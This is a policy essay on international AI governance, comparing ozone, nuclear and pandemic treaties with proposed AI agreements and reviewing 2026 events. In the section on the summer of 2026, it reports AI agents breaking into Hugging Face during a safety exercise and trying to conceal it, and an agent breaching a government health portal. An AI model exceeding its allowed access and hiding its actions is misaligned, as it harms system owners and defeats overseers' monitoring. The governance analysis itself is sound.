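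The Montreal Protocol banned its members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later from selling to them. The ban extended to products that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett gives this threat much of the credit for universal membership. Suppose joining costs a country 4 and losing trade with every other country would cost it 10. If members account for 30% of its trade, staying out costs only 3, so it stays out. If they account for half, staying out costs 5, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the next country. The drafters made sure the treaty would start beyond such a point by requiring that countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the gases ratify it before it took effect.

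The treaty has had failures too. Russia and several other former Soviet states missed the 1996 phase-out deadline and complied later with foreign help. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action and the emissions fell again. The violation took about six years to detect and will have only a small effect on the ozone layer's recovery, but six years would be far too long to detect a secret AI project.

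### Why one extension spread faster than the other

Both reforms started from an existing organisation. The IAEA had staff who could draft a protocol and a board that could approve it, and it had produced two new conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident. The ozone treaty had regular meetings, and its expert panels had to report on the science and on substitutes at least every four years. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation when its members negotiated over inspections, and one government's refusal ended the talks.

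Evidence that the existing rules were inadequate also helped in both cases. Iraq had passed its inspections while running a large secret programme, which made it hard to argue that the old inspections were enough. The ozone evidence was just as hard to dismiss once scientists had measured the chlorine.

The main differences were in the legal route and the consequences of refusing. A state can keep its old safeguards agreement indefinitely without signing the protocol, and usually loses little by doing so. The countries that export nuclear technology have discussed making the protocol a condition of supply, but in 2011 they applied it only to the most sensitive equipment and worded the rule so that Argentina and Brazil could qualify without it. A member of the ozone treaty can refuse an adjustment only by leaving the treaty, and would then face the trade ban.

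Even the ozone treaty's fast route, known as adjustment, would be slow for AI. An adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect, because members need six months' notice before the vote and another six months pass after formal notification. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed enough computing to reach a regulatory threshold at the start of that year could be trained with a third as much by the end. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme to approve a text for stronger inspections. Over six years, the computing required would fall 729-fold.

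### A treaty that pauses development only if auditors find a danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would impose its strictest duty only when auditors found a dangerous model. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and risk management. Government AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

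The treaty gives no figure for the threshold. The institutes would set and revise it, and decide how to count the operations. Negotiators might otherwise get stuck on the number, since the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whom they cite, would have governments review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold weakens by a factor of three between annual reviews but by only about 20% in two months.

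Letting specialists set the threshold could therefore allow faster changes than the ozone adjustments, but it would not settle who has the final say. Because of secrecy, each institute might be able to run the deepest tests only on its own country's models, so the others would have to trust its results. An institute that answers to a government might hesitate to rule against the best model its country's companies have made. China also had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

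A conditional treaty does offer something like the substitutes for CFCs. A company that fails an audit can try to make its model safer and then continue, whereas under a complete halt it has to give up the project. The company might even fund safety research in order to pass. But this depends on somebody knowing how to make the model safe, and the MIRI team thinks nobody knows how to do that for a superintelligence. The treaty also does little to disadvantage countries that stay out. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, but they include neither in the treaty.

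The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer to begin with a framework convention. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, it would set out general duties and leave the details to later protocols. Countries can easily fail to agree on those protocols, so Villalobos and Maas recommend listing them at the start, with dates for negotiating them. The framework would also need an institution from the beginning to check what members do.

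### MIRI's route from transparency to a halt

The MIRI team describes, but does not recommend, one possible six-stage path to its agreement. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would declare that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries would also start tracking chips and researching verification.

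In the second stage, each country would give the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential AI systems, covering what they can do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are. The reports would leave out the models themselves and their algorithms. Each country would also warn the other before starting a very large training run. In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate the limits on training, chips and research while testing the inspection methods on each other.

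The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. Governments would use the fifth to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, including how to control it and how to prevent a few people from using it to seize power. The sixth would be the safe development of superintelligence.

A cautious government could accept most of what the early stages require, and those stages would produce a chip inventory and tested equipment that a later regime would need. But the plan has no dates, and no event obliges anyone to move to the next stage. The team expects governments to advance as their political will grows. The plan also has no standing organisation until the fourth stage, so countries would negotiate the hardest terms without the staff and regular meetings that helped the IAEA and the ozone treaty. The largest step is from the third stage to the fourth, when two governments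 that have been exchanging information would have to stop their companies from building better models.

Once in force, the agreement could change much more quickly. Its technical body would regularly test permitted models, which could provide evidence of a gap before a disaster occurred. In an emergency, the body's director could lower the threshold immediately. The larger review conference would meet only every three years. At the threefold annual rate, the computing needed would fall 27-fold between meetings, and the team says the interval may have to be shorter.

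The MIRI team rightly sees the American and Chinese vetoes over amendments as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but the vetoes also let either government block stricter ones.

### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A compute threshold needs constant revision because compute is a proxy for what a model can do. If a treaty's obligations depended on the model's abilities instead, better algorithms would not weaken them, and governments would not need to keep agreeing on new numbers. For example, a treaty could require a pause when a model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The MIRI team would prefer to limit training by ability, but chose a compute threshold because a new model's abilities are so hard to predict.

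Tests during training only partly solve this. If inspectors test a model each time the total computing used to train it doubles, the model could become dangerous just after one test, and the total could nearly double before the next. More frequent tests would shorten the delay, but they would still detect a dangerous ability only after the model had acquired it, when somebody might already be able to steal the model.

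Tests can also miss an ability, because a small change in a question's wording can alter the result considerably and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, points out that tests can overstate danger too. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be no use to a real attacker, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

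He therefore recommends tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model than without it. Such a trial would take time, so the treaty would need a rule for what the developer may do in the meantime. If development continues until someone proves danger, the most convincing test may come too late.

Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers to show that a model is safe before continuing. Regulators in other dangerous industries work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, aims for a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. AI developers cannot yet support a figure like that with evidence, so a strict version of the rule might stop nearly all frontier work. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty is unclear about what happens when a test is inconclusive.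 The institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but states have to act only if the institutes decide that it does.

### When a trigger is crossed and governments do nothing

Under the conditional treaty, each state would be responsible for pausing its own companies. A state that let work continue on a model after an institute declared it dangerous would be breaking the treaty, but the treaty specifies no penalty. Other states would have to decide how to respond while the training run continued, and a run at a site with 100,000 H100s might last only 12 days.

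One way to reduce this risk is to have the strict outcome take effect unless governments agree to prevent it. The UN Security Council did this for Iran in 2015. It lifted its sanctions as part of the nuclear deal, but they would return 30 days after any party to the deal reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the Council's six earlier resolutions came back into force (Iran Watch, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025).

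Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, an emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless both leading governments approve it. Suppose each government independently has a 70% chance of supporting a stricter limit. Both will support it 49% of the time, so about half of emergency limits will lapse. If the limit instead stayed in force until both governments agreed to remove it, it would survive 91% of the time. Governments would be more reluctant to agree to this rule, because one international official could then impose limits that neither country could lift alone. They might accept it for small changes, such as lowering the limit by up to a factor of three in any year.

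A treaty could also set the cuts in advance, as the ozone treaty did with its percentages and dates. A training limit of 10^24 operations that fell threefold each year would reach about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Each cut would take effect unless governments agreed to stop it. The schedule would be wrong if progress sped up or slowed down, so the technical body would still have to check it against the models it tested.

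A default rule cannot force a government to comply. The sanctions on Iran returned automatically, but inspections required Iran's cooperation, and in June 2026, more than eight months later, inspectors had not regained access to its highly enriched uranium. An automatic rule is more likely to work for AI when other countries control something the violator needs every week or month, such as a renewable licence for its chips. Withholding a shipment of new chips would put pressure on a government over the following years, but it would not stop a training run on the chips already installed.

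## Whether disasters and warnings make states accept more oversight

Rules for tightening an agreement are of little use unless governments want to use them. Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to make governments willing. They argue that politicians find the dangers of AI abstract and will accept stricter control after seeing an AI do serious harm. Past disasters give this view some support, but the treaties that followed most quickly required little of governments, and the COVID-19 pandemic has so far produced an agreement that no country can yet ratify.

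### What has to happen at the same time

In the 1980s the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that three things must coincide for a government to suddenly act on a problem it has ignored for years. The problem becomes hard to deny, perhaps because of a disaster or a shocking statistic. Somebody already has a workable solution. And the politics are favourable, for example because a new leader has taken office or an industry has dropped its opposition. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. Those who benefit are often people who have promoted the same solution for years and can present it as the answer to whatever problem is in the news.

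A disaster draws attention to a problem and may make governments more willing to act, but it does not provide a solution. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a mild example. It made AI's abilities obvious to the public, and within about a year several governments had announced AI safety institutes and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. But the declaration was not binding, and nobody had a treaty text that the leading powers were ready to sign.

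Kingdon was studying the US government alone, but a treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at once. If political conditions favoured strict AI control 30% of the time in the United States and, independently, 30% of the time in China, they would favour it in both countries only 9% of the time. A shock that hits both countries could open both windows together, but a shock that hurts only one of them, or that each blames on the other, might not.

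### Three nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators rewrote their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute whose experts inspected member companies' plants and compared their performance. Other governments asked for information and reviewed their own plants. No treaty followed, because the accident had harmed nobody abroad and the United States could fix its own regulations. The IAEA began sending teams to review reactor safety, but only when a government invited them.

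The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until two days later, when workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a state to warn others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other makes it easier to ask for help. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that IAEA experts had written on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

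Neither convention allowed anyone to inspect a reactor or set rules for running one, though advocates of AI treaties often cite how quickly states agreed to them. The conventions dealt with Soviet silence about the accident more than with the unsafe reactor. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, eight years after the accident, and even that treaty relies on states reviewing each other's reports and carries no penalties.

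In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, which were rated at the top level of the international accident scale, as Chernobyl had been. The cause was clear and the IAEA had far more experience than in 1986, but its members agreed on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration. Most of the harm had fallen on Japan, and the warning system that Europe had lacked in 1986 was already in place.

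### Two epidemics

SARS, a new respiratory disease, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed nearly 800 before health workers stopped it that summer. China had been slow to report it. In 2005 governments adopted a much stronger version of the binding International Health Regulations. States must now tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the WHO can act on reports from other sources. Governments had asked for a revision as early as 1995, so SARS sped up work already under way. The much deadlier Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014 led to many calls for reform but no new binding agreement.

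COVID-19 was a far greater shock. Officially reported deaths exceed seven million, and estimates of the full toll range from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new agreement and adopted it in May 2025. They reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question, which was what countries should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous new germs.

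The global pandemic treaty has been signed, but countries still disagree about the terms for sharing data, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Poorer countries want firm guarantees that they will receive the vaccines and drugs developed from the data they share, and some want companies to sign contracts with the WHO before seeing the data. Wealthy countries have accepted that 20% of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they say that conditions on the data would slow research when speed matters most. The United States has left the WHO and is making its own deals with individual countries for the same data, which could weaken the shared system before it is set up.

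Governments cannot ratify the agreement until they settle this annex (Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026)). On 13 November 2026, after a ninth round of talks, they promised again to finish it by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported significant progress and three more rounds planned for early 2027. Even a finished agreement would add little oversight, because the text denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or changes to national law.

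This is a discouraging precedent for an AI framework convention that leaves the difficult terms to later protocols. Postponing such terms made adoption possible, but by the time governments returned to them, the pandemic had receded and one of the most important countries had left.

| Event | Harm across borders | Was the cause clear? | Existing body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Yes | IAEA | No treaty; reviews by invitation |
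| Chernobyl, 1986 | Across much of Europe | Yes | IAEA | Two binding conventions in five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Nearly 30 countries | Yes, within weeks | WHO | Stronger binding regulations in two years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | IAEA | Voluntary plan in six months |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Worldwide | The virus was; its origin is disputed | WHO | Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force |

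### Five conditions, and how far to trust them

Comparisons of these cases and the ozone hole suggest that five conditions make an international agreement more likely after a disaster: an organisation with technical experts and the standing to call governments together already exists; the cause is beyond serious dispute; the harm crosses borders; the main governments' interests align; and a solution is available that countries can adopt quickly.

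AI would currently do badly on several of these. No international body has the IAEA's combination of technical staff and authority to convene rivals. If an AI system brought down a power grid, investigators might have to work out whether the fault lay with the model, the company that installed it, or an attacker who had tampered with it. The developer would hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share all of it.

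The evidence for these conditions is thin, though they are sensible. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, and the table has only five cases. All five had an existing organisation to handle them, so they cannot show how much difference such an organisation makes. Agreement among the main governments is also almost the same thing as the result, so it hardly explains the result. If Chernobyl had produced no treaty, historians would probably have said that governments' interests were not aligned.

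The choice of cases is another weakness. People remember Chernobyl and COVID-19 because they were enormous, and they study Chernobyl partly because a treaty followed. A fair test would list all serious accidents of a certain size, including the forgotten ones, and count how often governments took any action. It would then check whether the conditions predict the results of cases that weren't used to draw them up. Until somebody does this, the conditions are more useful as a checklist for preparation than as a forecast.

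In these cases, governments fairly consistently regulated the failure they had just seen. After Chernobyl they required warnings because the Soviet Union had given none, and after SARS they required faster reporting because China's had been slow. They may respond to an AI disaster the same way. If trading software crashed the financial markets, governments might write strict rules for AI in banks but none for training frontier models.

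### Preparing for a crisis nobody wants

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper published in March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) accept that a crisis may be the only route left to binding agreements. Like Leicht, they think such agreements may become possible only once the consequences of inaction become too severe, but they say more about which crises would help.

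Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Every major economy suffered at once, and officials understood how the panic was spreading from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to intervene. The crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, built from an earlier forum, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Under one of the new rules, a bank that scores above a set threshold for importance to the world economy automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Some people want a similar trigger for AI models. Poorer countries had little say in the reforms, although the crisis had hurt them too.

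The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect. The malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but little else changed because no organisation had the job of responding.

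Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as the failure to avoid. The disease threatened everyone, but governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and rich countries secured vaccines for themselves first. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers equally, in a field where people already respect technical experts and some means of coordination exists.

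A worldwide banking failure caused by AI would fit that description well, but a laboratory losing control of a new model would fit it badly, especially if the laboratory belonged to one of the two leading powers and the other saw a chance to catch up or assign blame. So the crises most likely to make governments cooperate may teach them little about loss of control, the danger that most requires cooperation.

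The paper recommends doing the slow work beforehand. Diplomats would draft treaties in separable parts, as Leicht also recommends. The 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty went through fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. Governments would agree on red lines that trigger particular procedures when crossed, and set up private channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. National AI safety institutes would have formal emergency duties and teams that could work across borders. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Allies would prepare to investigate an incident together so they could agree quickly on its cause.

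It is hard to prepare a treaty in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments must settle its main obligations and broad approach to enforcement while drafting it, and they are deadlocked on those questions. Wilkinson and colleagues respond that a government can help write a text without promising to sign it. This makes it politically easier to take part, but it also gives a government less reason to be honest about what it would accept. Technical preparations are easier to justify, because a shutdown procedure or a hotline would be useful even if no treaty followed.

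They call their approach "explicitly second-best", since it would be better to agree before anyone was hurt. They also acknowledge that past crises have not reliably produced good rules. Officials who must act within weeks may adopt whatever text is available, including one that an industry or a single powerful country wrote for its own purposes.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A warning might persuade governments that a catastrophe is possible but leave them unsure how close they are to it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that knowing how close matters a great deal. They were interested in climate change, where warming beyond some unknown point could cause sudden and severe damage.

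Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea with a game played for real money. Each group had ten players, and each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1.00 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip anyone contributed, but lost €15 if the group's total contribution fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

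When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, their contributions gave them, on average, about an 85% chance of avoiding the loss. When they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, the chance was close to zero. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop groups from cooperating.

With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which together cost €6. If the other nine have paid their shares, a player who contributes nothing saves €6 but loses €15, so anyone who trusts the others has good reason to pay.

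If the threshold could be anywhere in a range, one more chip only makes the catastrophe a little less likely. Once the group's total is within the range, the chip is worth this much to the player who buys it:

€0.05 + €15 ÷ (width of the range in chips)

When the range is 100 chips, an expensive chip costs €1.00 and is worth €0.20 to the player who buys it, so nobody acting alone would buy one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2.00 in total, and the group would gain if its members kept buying. By this calculation, buying becomes worthwhile for the individual only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

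In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested ranges on both sides of that dividing line, with ten groups for each.

| What players knew about the threshold | Value of an extra €1.00 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
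| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 |

Real governments negotiate repeatedly, and they may learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people from an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of whatever they had left if the group paid too little. Some groups knew they needed to pay $120 in total, while others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received a surprise warning that narrowed it.

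The groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, compared with 42% for those that never learned more than the original range. Groups warned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did no better, at 38%. Those warned that it lay between $108 and $132 had a 61% chance, though with only ten groups of each kind this difference could be luck. The groups given this narrower range clearly paid more in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten paid the full $132 that would have made them safe, although on average about $2 more from each player would have been enough.

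Groups also kept their pledges less reliably as uncertainty grew. They paid about what they had pledged when they knew the threshold or received the precise warning. When the range stayed wide, they pledged less than they had proposed and then paid less than they had pledged.

For AI, the range is extremely wide. Nobody knows how much computing power or which combination of abilities would let a model escape human control. Proposed compute thresholds differ by at least a factor of ten thousand, and the dangerous level keeps shifting as algorithms improve. A frightening incident might convince governments that the loss would be enormous, but in these experiments doubt about the size of the loss did not prevent cooperation. A test showing that models above a certain scale reliably acquire a dangerous ability might do more good than a dramatic accident with an unclear cause.

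Student volunteers playing for a few euros are a weak guide to what presidents will do, and the games also differed from AI in two ways. Players' contributions were added together, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. Preventing a superintelligence is a weakest-link problem, like eradicating smallpox, because a single state's failure can defeat everyone else's efforts. Players also gained nothing by coming close to the threshold, whereas an AI company might gain by building the most capable model that is still safe. Both differences suggest that cooperation on AI would be harder than it was in the games.

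Governments can partly get around the problem by setting their own threshold. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations is a known number, even if the real danger begins somewhere else. If a country would lose its supply of chips for crossing the limit, it would have a reason to stop there whatever it believed about superintelligence. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend this kind of enforcement for climate change and point to the ozone treaty's trade ban as an example. A penalty can keep states to a limit even if they don't fear a catastrophe, but governments still have to be worried enough to agree to the penalty.

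### Learning from near misses

Governments survived Chernobyl and COVID-19 and could write new rules afterwards. They would have no second chance after permanently losing control to a superintelligence, so the evidence for stricter oversight would have to come from near misses and accidents with weaker systems.

The protection that near misses give depends on how many there are and how well governments use them. Suppose that each serious AI incident has a 10% chance of being the catastrophe, and otherwise has a 20% chance of leading to an agreement that removes the danger. The chance that the catastrophe comes before the agreement is then about 36%. If good preparation raised the chance of an agreement after each near miss to 50%, the risk would fall to 18%. This reduction is the best argument for the work that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. But if AI became so capable that half of all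 serious incidents were catastrophes, the risk would be 67% even with that preparation.

Near misses are also easy to misread. A company that stops an AI agent from escaping can present the episode as proof that its safeguards work. But the agents that people catch may be less capable than the ones they should worry about, so past containment is weak evidence that safeguards will hold against the next generation of models. The AI incidents of 2026 could be read either as proof that safeguards work or as a warning about more capable models.

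People also have to hear about a near miss for it to serve as a warning. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided a crash after the same mistake. Their company had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for pilots. The space agency NASA ran it so that crews could report mistakes without going to the regulator that might punish them.

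AI developers have stronger reasons to stay silent, since a report could reveal a commercial secret or a weakness attackers could use. A treaty could require states to tell each other about serious AI incidents, including those that did no harm, and could protect the people who report them. This duty to warn would add little depth to a regime, because it would restrict no research and need no inspectors. But governments accepted a duty to warn within five months of Chernobyl, so it may be among the easier obligations to agree on before a worse accident.

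## What governments were willing to accept in 2026

By early December 2026, the leaders of 20 countries had asked governments to explore a new international institution for AI. The United States and China had promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and Britain was trying to get the G20 to agree on safeguards within a year. Governments had clearly moved since 2023, when Trager saw little potential for an international regime to expand its role. But none of these steps would let a foreign inspector into a data centre or stop a company from training a model.

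### An alarming model and a summer of break-ins

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across the industry and the US government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health services.

The model affected American policy towards China before any disaster happened. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue his talks with Beijing on AI but found it uninterested. He said the team's attitude changed within a few weeks in the spring. By the time President Trump visited Beijing in May, officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel for AI.

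In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agents also tried to conceal what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Mythos had already raised fears about what people could do with a powerful model, and the summer incidents suggested that developers could not always keep their own agents inside a test.

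The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI said the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess evidence. The panel can advise governments but cannot set rules for them.

More trouble followed in the autumn, though AI's role is less certain. A series of technology outages disrupted work and travel, and a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, though investigators had not yet established who was responsible. Burnham also said that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That rise may partly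 reflect greater attention to AI. Smout and Piper write more cautiously in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that the outages increased discussion of how AI speeds up the discovery of flaws in old software.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

Norway and Finland led a group that published a joint statement on frontier AI during the gathering of leaders for the UN General Assembly. The signatories said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,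 enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Accounts differ on who signed the call for control of frontier AI models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted over 20 leaders, while the Future of Life Institute's response, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), referred to 22 countries. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

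France was not among the signatories on 21 September, although President Macron argued for stronger controls at the General Assembly the next day. Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, so her signature does not count as his. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were not among the signatories either. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

Signing placed little burden on these governments. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories were mainly asking for checks on other countries' companies. Only a law can make testing mandatory, and the United States and China, the two countries best placed to pass one for those developers, did not sign. The statement also has no budget, deadline or definition of a capability threshold. Even if states created the institution, they would only have to meet when a threshold was crossed,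 whereas the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed would require them to pause development.

Some of the signatories have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making frontier chips, and the European Union is a large market for AI products. Leicht expected smaller AI powers to avoid proposals that might lose them access to American chips and models, yet Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed this one. It may have been mild enough for them to feel safe signing.

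Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the statement but wanted much more. He asked every country to license AI development, make company executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The signatories could try barring companies together without US consent. They would have to give up some of the best AI products, so doing it would be far stronger evidence of what they were willing to accept than signing the statement.

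The General Assembly could set up an advisory body by majority vote, but it could not make the United States admit inspectors. The day after the leaders' statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

### An incident channel without a threshold

The United States and China had been considering an emergency line for AI since 2023, when Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. Talks in Switzerland the next year went badly. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Sullivan said Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But in November 2024 the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command and control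 of nuclear weapons.

Alarm over Mythos revived the idea. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, for about eight hours. They discussed how each country might notify the other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid and constructive. The White House then announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass people at everything.

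Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each government would have to tell the other. The Tribune contrasted the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's. Triolo also said that both governments would first need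 to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, because officials cannot pass on incidents they don't know about.

A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten AI accidents a year in one country damage systems in the other, and that each has a 5% chance of being mistaken for a deliberate attack. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 40%. If prompt warnings cut the 5% to 1%, the yearly chance falls to about 10%. The channel would not reduce the number of accidents, though, so it would do little about a system that caused a catastrophe by itself.

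Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said these limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

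Trump and Xi's differences over AI were obvious when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the week of the Asia-Pacific summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. In his summit remarks, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI almost completely good.

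Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concluded that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

Bessent said the same day that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raised the question of whether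 a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

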